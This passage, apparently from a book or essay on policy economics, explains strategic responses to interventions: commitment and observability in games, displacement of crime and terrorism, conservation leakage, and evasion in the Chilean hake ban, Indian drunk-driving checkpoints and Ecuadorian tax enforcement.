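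Either error could lead to a bad decision. If the machinery cost 18, a firm that competes on quantity and ignores its rival's response would turn it down and miss a gain of 2. If it cost 21.5, a firm that competes on price and makes the same mistake would buy it and lose 0.78.

In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) explained this difference by how one firm's aggressive move, meaning a higher output or a lower price, changes its rival's *marginal* profit, the extra profit the rival would earn by being slightly more aggressive itself. In the quantity example, each extra unit from Firm 1 lowers what the rival would earn from another unit of its own, so the rival produces less, and the outputs are called strategic substitutes. In the price example, a cut by Firm 1 makes a cut more worthwhile for the rival too, so the prices are strategic complements. The distinction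 also applies outside business. Arms purchases, for example, are strategic complements when one state buys more weapons because its neighbour has.

An opponent may also respond somewhere the planner isn't looking. Bulow and colleagues focused mainly on firms that sell in several markets. A firm that expands in one market may raise or lower its own costs in another, and its competitors there will adjust. Whether the firm gains depends on whether its costs rise or fall and whether those competitors retreat or compete harder.

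A firm that foresees all this may invest more or less than its direct savings would justify. In the 1983 version of the paper, Bulow and colleagues showed that firms competing in strategic complements will underinvest in fixed costs. Earlier studies had instead stressed that established firms build excess capacity. Those studies focused on potential entrants, which enter only if their total profit would justify it, whereas an existing competitor considers only the profit from its next unit or price change.

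Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) named these strategies in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. A firm uses the puppy-dog ploy when it avoids cutting its costs so as not to provoke a price war. Other investments make a firm less aggressive. Advertising, for example, may win loyal customers who would pay full price anyway, so the firm has less reason to offer discounts. If rivals would respond to its higher prices by raising theirs, the firm gains by advertising heavily and becoming a fat cat. If rivals would respond by expanding, it should advertise less and keep a lean and hungry look.

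Governments face a similar choice over export subsidies. Suppose Firm 1 sells everything abroad and its government pays it a subsidy of 3 per unit, which lowers its costs just as the machinery did. If the firms compete on quantity, Firm 1's profit rises by 20 and the subsidy costs the government 18, so the country gains 2. This gain depends on the rival cutting its output in response. If the rival had kept its output the same, the country would have lost 2.25.

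If the firms compete on price, the same subsidy costs the government 26.4 but raises the firm's profit by only 20.72, so the country loses 5.68. A small export tax of 0.5 per unit would instead lead both firms to charge more and raise the country's income from 18 to about 18.08. The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer made the case for subsidies in 1985, and Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman made the case for taxes a year later. A trade ministry therefore needs to know how firms in an industry compete before it can tell whether to subsidize or tax exports, but how they compete is often hard to establish.

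### When moving first is an advantage

The export subsidy raised the country's income from 16 to 18. Firm 1 could have earned 18 without a subsidy if it had been able to commit to producing 6 units before its rival chose. The rival's best response to 6 is 3, which leaves the price at 6. Firm 1 then makes a profit of 3 on each unit, or 18 in total, which is 2 more than it earns with neither the subsidy nor commitment.

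Firm 1's commitment to 6 units has to be real, because once the rival has settled on 3, Firm 1 would rather produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival that suspects this won't settle on 3, and unless Firm 1 can show that its output is fixed, both firms will produce 4 again. If Firm 1 produced 6 without the rival knowing, the rival would still produce 4 and Firm 1 would earn only 12. The subsidy solves the problem by making 6 units Firm 1's most profitable choice.

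Moving first is sometimes the worse position. If the two firms set prices and Firm 1 has to commit first, it will charge about 6.2 and earn 18.08, while its rival can then undercut it slightly and earn about 18.65.

Even a real commitment may fail if the follower can't see it clearly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the slightest error in what the follower sees removes the leader's advantage altogether. An and Tambe's small game shows why. A leader who commits to *b* gets the reply *d* and a payoff of 4, while a leader who commits to *a* gets the reply *c* and a payoff of 3. Suppose the follower misreads the leader's move one time in a hundred. A follower who is certain that the leader plays *b* will dismiss any sign of *a* as a misreading and still reply with *d*. The leader can then switch to *a* and get 5, so playing *b* for certain can't be an equilibrium.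 Unless someone randomises, the only equilibrium is *a* followed by *c*, which gives the leader 3 instead of 4.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. If the leader in the small game plays a about 2% of the time, the follower can no longer dismiss a sign of a as a mistake. The follower replies to such a sign with c about half the time, which is just enough to discourage the leader from playing a more often. The leader averages 3.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

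Both equilibria are mathematically valid, so predicting which one people are likely to play takes evidence. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had people play three versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, in which the second player got signals of differing quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted, and the results gave some support to the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* gives another reason to doubt that small errors matter so much. Leaders often know things that followers don't, such as their own costs, so followers can't be certain in advance what a leader will do and have more reason to take an imperfect signal seriously.

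A follower may also have to pay to find out what the leader has done. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader's move gives both sides the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe it at all. A follower who already expects a particular move has no reason to pay to check it, so the leader has no reason to stick to it. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, showed that contests in which the follower can buy a signal of whatever precision it likes have an equilibrium, with some randomising, that preserves the whole value of commitment.

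Security planners often assume that attackers can see all their defenses. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, argued that it is prudent to assume terrorists have all the information they need, partly because al-Qaeda tells its operatives to gather it. With a single attack and freely movable guards, the assumption does little harm, since the best allocation is the same whether or not the attacker can observe it. Korzhyk and colleagues also tested harder cases, using 1,000 randomly generated ten-target games for each combination of settings. When guards had to cover targets in fixed groups, as air marshals do on a round trip, a single attacker's ability to observe changed the best allocation in fewer than 6% of games. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it changed the best allocation much more often.

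One of their examples has three targets, one guard and two simultaneous attacks. If the first, most sensitive target is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. An attack on either of the others causes a loss of 3 if the target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker can see how often the guard visits each target, the defender should send the guard to the sensitive target two thirds of the time, which is enough to divert both attacks to the other targets and gives an expected loss of 5. If the attacker can't see how often the guard visits each target, the guard has no deterrent effect and reduces the loss at the sensitive target by only 1. In equilibrium, the defender therefore leaves that target unguarded and the attacker always hits it, which raises the expected loss to 12.5. A defender in this position would do better with uniformed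 guards than with undercover officers.

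## Substitution of other targets, methods and places

When a government guards one target or closes one smuggling route, the people it is trying to stop may turn to another. How much this matters depends on how many of the prevented acts reappear in another form, and on how harmful the replacements are. Let *d* be the share of prevented acts that reappear, and let *k* be the harm each replacement does compared with the act it replaces. Then:

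offset ratio = d × k

A policy backfires if the offset ratio, *d* × *k*, exceeds 1. Suppose a policy stops 100 attacks that would each have injured one person. If 60 attacks happen elsewhere instead (*d* = 0.6) and each injures two people (*k* = 2), the replacements injure 120 people, and the offset ratio is 1.2. There are 40 fewer attacks but 20 more injuries, so a planner who counts only attacks will think the policy worked.

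Even if every prevented act reappears, the policy keeps three quarters of its benefit if those acts do only a quarter of the harm. When a policy also reduces crime in places it didn't target, *d* is negative and the total benefit is larger than the benefit in the targeted places.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings of American airliners, including failed attempts. From 5 January 1973, US airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the next three years.

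In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), the economist William Landes estimated how many hijackings there would have been without screening. He used data up to the end of 1972 to measure how hijackings varied with the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then projected the pattern forward, keeping the chance of capture at its 1972 level of 81%. He forecast 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that occurred, although his summary gives the upper figure as 67. Screening added about $194 million to security costs over the period, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking deterred.

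To test whether hijacking had simply been a fad, Landes used foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19%, while raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have cut them by 55 to 63%. A treaty is harder to rule out as a cause, because Cuba and the United States each agreed to extradite or punish hijackers in February 1973, weeks after screening began. But the treaty probably explains only a small part of the fall, since only a quarter of the hijackers in 1972 had been trying to reach Cuba, compared with 96% in 1969.

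Landes counted only hijackings, so he couldn't tell whether would-be hijackers had turned to other crimes. Enders and Sandler looked at several kinds of terrorist attack together and found that kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose as hijackings fell. Their model relates the number of attacks of each kind in a quarter to the recent numbers of every kind, and tests whether those numbers shifted when a new policy began. They also found that after the United States fortified its embassies, hostage sieges fell in the long run but assassinations rose.

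Kidnappers and hijackers can both hope for ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity, so it is plausible that terrorists would replace one with the other. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that terrorists moved mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. If so, *k* was above 1, and the detectors could have backfired even if some of the prevented hijackings had no replacement.

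Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found only seven moderately rigorous policy evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. Five of the seven covered airport security in the 1970s, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes. The combined estimate was 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. The change in the total was not statistically significant.

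If the estimates are exactly right, *d* is 6.8/6.25, or about 1.09, so other attacks slightly more than replaced the hijackings. But the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the total rose, fell or stayed the same. They also count every attack equally, so they leave out *k*. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so the studies largely cover the same events and provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

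Quarterly counts can show that hijackings dropped in early 1973 by more than they usually fluctuated and that other attacks rose at about the same time, but not that the same people were responsible for both changes. Kidnappings might have increased in those years anyway, and there is no way to observe what would have happened without metal detectors.

The would-be hijackers may not all have been potential kidnappers. The records that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler chart include American domestic flights that asylum seekers forced to Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat would have done little to help them get there. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, examined 828 hijackings before 1986 and found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely. But when they separated hijackers by motive, they found that the policies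 they studied had significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. If screening mostly stopped people who weren't terrorists, something else may explain much of the rise in kidnappings. However, the study could have missed a small effect on terrorist hijackings.

The evidence that screening reduced hijackings is therefore strong, but the evidence that it caused most of the increase in other attacks is weaker. Hijackings partly rebounded between 1978 and 1981, as some hijackers smuggled plastic guns past the detectors and others threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable.

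### How much crime moves

Car theft in Britain shows substitution more clearly. Steering-column locks became compulsory on new cars there in 1970, and new cars' share of all stolen cars fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But the overall theft rate hardly changed, because thieves took older cars instead. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, a guide to displacement for police analysts, calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains. The loss may have been temporary, since the locks seem to have eventually reduced joyriding and other thefts for short-term use.

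A German law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets also made motorbikes harder to steal, because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot. Motorbike thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, while bicycle thefts rose at first but ended below their 1980 level. Even if every extra car theft was a displaced motorbike theft, *d* was only 6,000/100,000, or 0.06. The extra car thefts would have cancelled the benefit only if each did about 17 times as much harm as a motorbike theft.

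The German result is closer to the norm. In 2009 the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making particular crimes harder or riskier, for example with locks or better lighting. Across 574 separate checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion of benefits in 27%. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of 43 studies of interventions in areas larger than a few streets, also found displacement to be uncommon.

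These percentages measure how often displacement appeared, not *d*, and one large shift could outweigh many small ones. Guerette and Bowers also counted any evidence consistent with displacement or diffusion, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating their figures only as a general guide. The figures do show that displacement is far from inevitable.

Police in many cities now concentrate on "hot spots", the small places where much of a city's crime occurs. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, mention studies that found half of all crime in such places. By the mid-2010s, two systematic reviews of mostly American research had concluded that extra policing reduced crime at hot spots and that nearby streets tended to benefit too.

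Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, thought this conclusion was too confident. The typical study gave extra policing to fewer than 30 hot spots, too few to detect small changes nearby. Some studies looked only one or two blocks away, and some checked for displacement only after the extra policing ended. Yet many estimates in one of the reviews were implausibly precise. Eight of the 13 estimates of the effect on nearby areas had a p-value below 0.001, a level of precision that Blattman and colleagues never reached in a far larger study.

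### The Bogotá experiment

That study took place in Bogotá in 2016, after a new mayor promised to send more police and better city services to the streets with the most crime. Blattman and colleagues selected 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, and assigned them at random. Police nearly doubled their patrols on 756 segments for eight months, adding 77 minutes a day to the usual 92. The city chose 201 segments for better lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 of these also got the extra patrols.

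Random assignment makes the streets comparable, but if patrols displace thieves to a nearby unpatrolled street, that street is no longer a fair comparison. Blattman and colleagues therefore treated streets within 250 metres of an intervention as a separate group and used more distant streets to represent normal conditions. Police records covered all 136,984 street segments in the city, so the researchers could look for small changes across tens of thousands of streets.

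| | Estimated change in reported crimes over eight months |
|---|---|
| Streets with extra patrols or services | −101 |
| Streets within 250 metres | +914 |
| Total | +813 |

The total is equivalent to about 2% of the city's reported crime, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 583 crimes to a rise of 1,720. Blattman and colleagues do not treat it as strong evidence that the policy backfired. The result is more useful as an upper limit on how much the policy could have reduced crime. The working paper rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2 to 3%, and the published version (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit at 2%.

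If the estimates were exact, there would have been nine extra crimes nearby for every one prevented. Displacement alone can't explain that, because thieves can't move more crimes than they were going to commit. More likely, both figures are imprecise. The rise nearby is an estimated 0.017 extra crimes per street near the extra patrols, multiplied by about 52,000 streets, so a tiny error in the first number changes the total a lot. When Blattman and colleagues instead counted how many patrolled streets were close to each street, the estimated effect of patrols nearby became slightly negative. They also couldn't measure crimes that moved more than 500 metres.

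The effect seems to have depended on the type of crime. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between property and violent crime is significant at the 10% level. The extra patrols didn't increase arrests, so a thief who found a police officer on one street could still look for money on the next. A fight that a passing patrol prevents may not happen later or elsewhere, and the mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights.

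On the 75 streets that got both patrols and services, reported crimes fell by 57%, though this figure depends on adjustments for earlier crime levels. Blattman and colleagues roughly estimated that if every street in the programme had got both, there would have been 373 fewer crimes on those streets but still 664 more in total.

*Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* (Collazos, García and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment in Medellín, Colombia, where 384 of 967 hot spots received extra patrols for six months. Blattman and colleagues describe the direct effects as small and the effect on total crime as very uncertain, although car thefts fell both on the patrolled streets and nearby. In earlier studies, round-the-clock police guards in parts of London and Buenos Aires had not displaced crime to other areas. The two Colombian experiments give planners a reason not to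 assume that nearby streets will benefit, especially when the target is theft, but they don't overturn the finding that displacement is usually partial.

### What makes switching hard

British post offices once put up barriers to stop robbers from reaching over the counter. Some robbers came back with sledgehammers but had little success, and few crimes moved elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing contrasts such "broad-spectrum" measures, which also work against variations on a crime, with those that stop only one technique. One popular and effective bicycle lock failed when thieves discovered they could open it with a cheap ballpoint pen.

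A blocked offender compares the best remaining option with giving up. Suppose a robber values an over-the-counter raid on a post office at 10, a sledgehammer raid at 4 and giving up at 5. If a barrier makes the over-the-counter raid impossible, the robber gives up, because the sledgehammer raid is still possible but worth less than giving up. If the barrier were flimsier and a sledgehammer raid were worth 8, the robber would switch to the sledgehammer, and the barrier would have reduced the value of robbing the post office by only 2.

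An offender's next-best option is usually worse if it is unlike the original. An older car is a good substitute for a new one, and a thief who can steal one can probably steal the other. A bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorbike if the thief wants excitement or has a long way to travel home, and the thief may not know how to steal a car. Offenders also have to find out about the alternatives, which may take time.

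Substitution also depends on motive, because an impulsive offender may give up at the first obstacle while a professional will look for a way round it. The large fall in German motorbike thefts suggests that many of the thieves acted on impulse. Terrorist groups and drug traffickers can plan for months, so findings about ordinary crime probably understate how readily they switch.

### Drug routes and farmland

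In the 1980s the United States increased its efforts against cocaine smuggling in the Caribbean and southern Florida, and traffickers sent more cocaine through Mexico. How much of the trade moved is hard to measure because nobody has a full record of smuggled cocaine, and seizures depend partly on where the police look. If police move from one coast to another, seizures can shift even if smugglers haven't changed their routes.

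Blattman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from within Mexico, where Melissa Dell found in 2015 that trafficking moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased. They also cite an experiment in India in which drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. For traffickers, a new route may be only slightly more expensive than the old one, so *d* can be close to 1. If rival gangs fight over the new route, *k* may exceed 1 even if the amount of cocaine stays the same.

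Conservationists face a similar problem, which they call *leakage*. When they protect one piece of land, developers may clear another. Weinhold and Andersen (2026), in *Conservation Strategies in Contested Environments*, quote estimates that 20 to 50% of the area taken out of development is replaced by development elsewhere. For reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon, the estimate is only about 10 to 15%.

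Protecting the land that developers want most, because it is in the greatest danger, can do more harm than good. Suppose a developer will clear one of two forests. The first is worth 9 as farmland and has an environmental value of 2. The second is worth 8 as farmland and has an environmental value of 10. The developer would choose the first forest, so a conservation group protects it. The developer then clears the second, which is nearly as good for farming. The group has saved an environmental value of 2 and lost 10. Here *d* is 1 and *k* is 5, so the policy backfires badly.

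Weinhold and Andersen simulated a contest over 100 plots of land, each with a random value for farming and another for conservation. Farmers and conservationists take turns claiming one plot at a time. With 100% leakage, farmers can always claim another plot when conservationists take one they wanted. With 50% leakage, farmers lose one of their remaining claims for every two such plots taken, and with no leakage they lose one for every such plot.

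They compared several rules for choosing plots, running each on 500 random maps. With full leakage, conservationists who always took the best remaining farmland did no better than those choosing at random, because the farmers moved to other plots. If the farmers ignored the conservationists' plans, the best rule was to take plots that scored highly on both farming and conservation value. If the farmers hurried to claim good farmland that the conservationists were likely to want, the best rule was to take the plots with the highest environmental value, whatever the level of leakage. Some landowners in the United States have hurried in this way, cutting timber early or destroying habitat to avoid restrictions under the Endangered Species Act.

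In another version, both sides had to buy land at its farming value. Buying the plots with the most environmental value per dollar, as planners often try to do, worked less well than buying those with the highest environmental value. The per-dollar rule favors cheap land, which farmers don't want and which may have been safe anyway, over the expensive land that conservationists have to compete for. It also did worse when Weinhold and Andersen replaced the random values with data from Bolivia.

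The simulations show what happens if developers behave in these ways, but not how often they do. Both sides follow fixed rules, and the simulated grid ignores which plots are next to each other. The amount of leakage is an input to the model, so a planner would have to estimate it for a particular region.

### Broad measures and total counts

A measure is harder to evade if it also covers close substitutes for its target. British thieves could turn to older cars because the steering-lock rule applied only to new ones. Requiring locks on every car would have cost more but left no cars without them to steal. Similarly, a limit on the total area that farmers can clear is less likely to shift clearing elsewhere than a ban on clearing one forest.

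The same idea may help explain why studies that compare whole cities usually find less crime where there are more police, while moving patrols around Bogotá had little effect on total crime. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a larger police force may raise the risk of being caught on every street, so thieves can't avoid it by moving to another street.

Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) conclude in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that governments rely too much on defences that deflect attacks elsewhere and too little on operations against terrorist groups. Successful operations protect every target at once, as in Powell's model.

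Even a broad measure can fail. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy on terrorism included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. Enders and Sandler found that it had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Operations against terrorist groups can also provoke retaliation.

Broad measures can also cause losses, because they may restrict useful activities along with harmful ones. In Weinhold and Andersen's simulations, lower leakage sometimes increased the overall loss to society. When farmers couldn't replace the plots they lost, some excellent farmland went to conservation for little environmental gain. A planner therefore has to weigh the losses from restricting more substitutes against the harm those substitutes would do.

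The planner has to measure the total harm, which can mean looking beyond the planner's own jurisdiction. Gaibulloev and Sandler warn that stronger defences in the United States and other rich countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have pushed terrorists towards less secure countries. A government that counted only attacks at home would record this as a success. Recorded offences can also fall because offenders conceal them, as when Chilean fish sellers hid their illegal stock.

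A study with a comparison group can overstate a measure's effect if offenders switch to targets in that group. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a shopping centre that tries to protect women over 60 from purse thieves and uses thefts from women aged 45 to 59 to estimate what would have happened without the measure. Suppose each group suffered 100 thefts a year before the measure. The measure prevents 40 thefts from the older women, but the thieves steal 20 more purses from the younger ones. An analyst who compares the 60 thefts in the first group with the 120 in the second would conclude that the measure prevented 60 thefts, but the total fell by only 20, from 200 to 180.

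The Center suggests comparing the older women with a group that the thieves are less likely to turn to, such as men carrying wallets, or with shoppers in another district. It also advises police to list the most likely substitutes before they choose a measure. They can then collect data on those substitutes from the start, and may be able to block some in advance.

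## Evasion that hides the targeted behaviour

A fish seller can respond to a ban by switching to a different fish, which is substitution, or by selling the banned fish from a cooler behind the stall, which is evasion. Counting related acts or nearby places helps to reveal substitution but not evasion, because the planner is already counting the right act in the right place and missing the sales that are hidden.

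Suppose 100 stalls sell a banned fish, and inspections cut the number selling it openly to 60. If 15 of the other 40 now sell it hidden in a cooler, the offset ratio is 15/40, or 0.375. An inspector who counts only the fish on display will estimate the ratio as 0.

Sometimes people evade a measure just by changing a label. Fewer American families received welfare after the welfare-to-work reforms. But according to *Strategic Adjustment*, the reforms also gave states an incentive to move people onto disability benefits, where they no longer counted as welfare recipients.

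### The hake ban in Chile

Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more Pacific hake than any other fish, and overfishing has badly depleted it. The government bans catching and selling hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Small fishing crews are hard to police because they work at night from hundreds of scattered villages. So in 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, focused enforcement on the outdoor markets where most people buy hake. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report a randomised experiment they built into this campaign.

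The experiment covered 106 circuits, groups of market vendors who travel together and set up in different neighbourhoods on different days of the week. In 83 of them, chosen at random, pairs of inspectors visited the stalls. They could confiscate any hake on sale and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited some circuits once a week and others twice. They followed a regular timetable in some circuits and came on randomly varied days in others. Sernapesca also ran an information campaign in randomly chosen areas, using letters, flyers and posters to ask people to respect the ban. Only nine circuits got neither inspections nor the campaign.

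To find out what vendors were really selling, the researchers hired 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during September and asked for hake even if none was on display. They didn't know which markets Sernapesca was inspecting, and the researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had offered the shoppers hake.

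The shoppers found two common tricks. Some vendors hid the fish, often in a cooler behind the board listing their prices. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen hake from August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake in September was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell it.

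After inspections began, 7.2% of vendors in the inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. In uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one, the shoppers found no vendors doing either.

Inspections made vendors 17.8 percentage points less likely to sell fresh hake openly. When hidden and frozen hake are included, the reduction is 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that evasion cancelled about 27% of the apparent benefit (1 − 13/17.8), but both have wide margins of error. The comparison group also widened the gap between them. A few vendors there froze hake in the first week and then stopped, apparently because they realised that inspectors would rarely come, so total sales in that group fell further than open sales did. The shoppers' direct observations are therefore better evidence of evasion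 than the gap between the two estimates.

The shoppers could record only whether a stall would sell them hake, not how much it sold. A vendor who hides fish loses passing customers, so the quantity sold may have fallen by more than these figures suggest. Fishermen who supplied inspected circuits were 24 percentage points more likely to say they had earned less that September than the previous September. This suggests some of the effect reached the fishermen, although they were recalling their earnings nearly a year later.

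The information campaign reduced total availability by 13.1 points, about as much as inspections did. The shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in circuits that had only the campaign. Vendors have no reason to hide fish from customers, and hiding it wouldn't win back those who had decided not to buy it. Combining the campaign with inspections brought no clear extra benefit.

### What vendors learned from each visit

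The effect of inspections depended heavily on how Sernapesca scheduled them.

| Inspection schedule | Reduction in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| Once a week | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 | $17.79 |

The costs are based on the assumption that the hake catch falls in proportion to sales. By the same calculation, the information campaign cost $4.98 per fish saved.

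The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between one and two visits a week is not (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the extra visits did harm, but there is no sign that they helped, even though they nearly doubled the cost.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the poor results of frequent visits with a model in which vendors learn two things from each inspection. They learn that inspectors are likely to come back, which discourages them from selling hake. They also learn how inspectors search, for example that they rarely look in the coolers at the back, which makes hiding safer. A vendor who decides not to sell hake gets 0, and the other two options are worth:

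selling openly: v − Ωp

selling secretly: v − Ωp(1 − g) − c

Here *v* is the profit from selling hake, *Ω* the fine, *p* the vendor's estimate of the chance of an inspection, *g* the chance that hiding works if an inspector comes, and *c* the cost of hiding.

Suppose selling hake is worth $20 a day, the fine is $200 and hiding the fish costs $4 in lost sales. After one or two visits from inspectors, a vendor puts the chance of an inspection at 15% and doesn't yet know how to hide the fish. Selling openly is worth 20 − 200 × 0.15, or −$10, so the vendor stops. After several more visits, the vendor puts the chance at 18% but has learned to hide the fish well enough to fool inspectors 60% of the time. Selling secretly is now worth 20 − 200 × 0.18 × 0.4 − 4, or $1.60, so the vendor goes back to selling hake despite expecting more inspections.

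More frequent visits speed up both kinds of learning. In simulations, frequent visits worked better than less frequent ones at first, worse from about the 12th period to the 24th, and better again in the long run, when vendors had little left to learn about hiding. The argument for fewer visits therefore applies to a short campaign, such as a one-month ban, but may not apply to permanent enforcement.

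The shoppers' records fit this account. Vendors in circuits visited once a week and those in circuits visited twice a week behaved alike early in the month and diverged later. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the vendors still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit nearly all were. But the researchers had not specified these tests of learning in advance, and the percentages describe only the vendors who kept selling.

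When visits were predictable, vendors could also learn where and when to sell. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays without inspections, and more likely to hide it or close the stall where inspectors had been. Moving sales to other places and times left vendors with less need to hide anything. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the rest because Sernapesca did not choose at random which markets within a circuit to inspect.

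### Drunk drivers and police checkpoints

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that also compared predictable with unpredictable enforcement, at 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, then held evening checkpoints only at the top-ranked place, as far as possible on the same day of the week. Others rotated among the three places on random days, and a comparison group ran no campaign. Drivers were not used to checkpoints, because they were rare without a campaign. Surveyors saw only seven on 925 nights at comparison stations.

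In areas with rotating checkpoints, night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36% during the campaign and the 90 days after it, although the estimate for deaths is less certain. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. In their abstract, Banerjee and colleagues attribute falls of 17% in accidents and 25% in deaths to rotating checkpoints, but in their results these are the averages for all stations that ran checkpoints.

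At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the weeks passed, especially if they checked often. Accidents did not clearly fall, which suggests that many drivers had changed their route rather than stopped driving drunk. Counting arrests was therefore misleading, just as it was misleading to count the hake that fish vendors had on display. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught per night held steady.

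Banerjee and colleagues infer from a model fitted to the data that drivers who avoided fixed checkpoints moved to the third-ranked road, where they thought they were least likely to meet the police. Most don't seem to have moved to the second-ranked road. When the police held one last checkpoint there, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers in areas with fixed checkpoints than in the comparison group, and 63% fewer in areas with rotating ones. Only about 60% of stations held this last checkpoint, though the researchers found no sign that this biased the comparison.

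Unpredictable enforcement worked better than a routine in both experiments, but their results on frequency differed. In Rajasthan, accidents fell further where the police checked more often, although the estimates are too noisy to establish the pattern. One plausible reason for the difference is that fish vendors could learn how to get through an inspection, while drivers could learn where a checkpoint was but not how to beat a breathalyser.

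### Higher revenue, higher costs

Some people evade a rule by correcting the figure that the authorities check and changing another that they can't check. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct their tax returns, because they had reported less revenue than their customers, banks and other sources had reported for them. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the returns before and after the notices.

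Between 11% and 19% of companies filed an amended return, depending on the year, though some of the others may never have received the email. Companies that raised their reported revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice gave the amount, and by 36 cents when it didn't. But they also claimed 96 cents of extra costs for each dollar of extra revenue.

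Companies pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. If a company's claimed costs had stayed the same, each extra dollar of revenue would have added a dollar to its taxable profit. It actually added 4 cents:

offset ratio = 1 − 0.04/1 = 0.96

The tax authority's sample notice listed revenue of $190,500 on the return and $255,300 from other sources. A company that responded in the average way would have raised its reported revenue by about $60,300 and its reported costs by about $57,900, leaving $2,400 more profit to tax. This ratio of added costs to added revenue covers only companies that raised their revenue. The authority would have gained $193 million if every company in the last two of the three rounds had corrected its revenue in full and left its costs alone, but it collected about $2 million from all three rounds.

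Carrillo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that most of the companies were correcting honest mistakes, though some may have been. Costs rose almost exactly in line with revenue, even when the sums ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Among the companies that raised their revenue, 38% had originally reported none. The most common change was to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority can't easily check.

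Some of the new costs may still have been real. The authority tends to audit companies whose profits look low for their revenue, so a company that wants to declare only a small profit looks less suspicious if it also declares little revenue. It may then leave out real costs too. When a notice forces it to declare more revenue, it can add back the missing costs, invent new ones or do both to keep its taxable profit almost unchanged.

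A tax authority that can verify companies' revenue but not their costs has to either find a way to verify costs or design a tax that doesn't depend on the costs it can't verify. For example, it could allow companies to deduct only costs that it can easily verify, or tax revenue instead of profit. Under either design, honest companies would lose legitimate deductions.

### Crowding at a threshold

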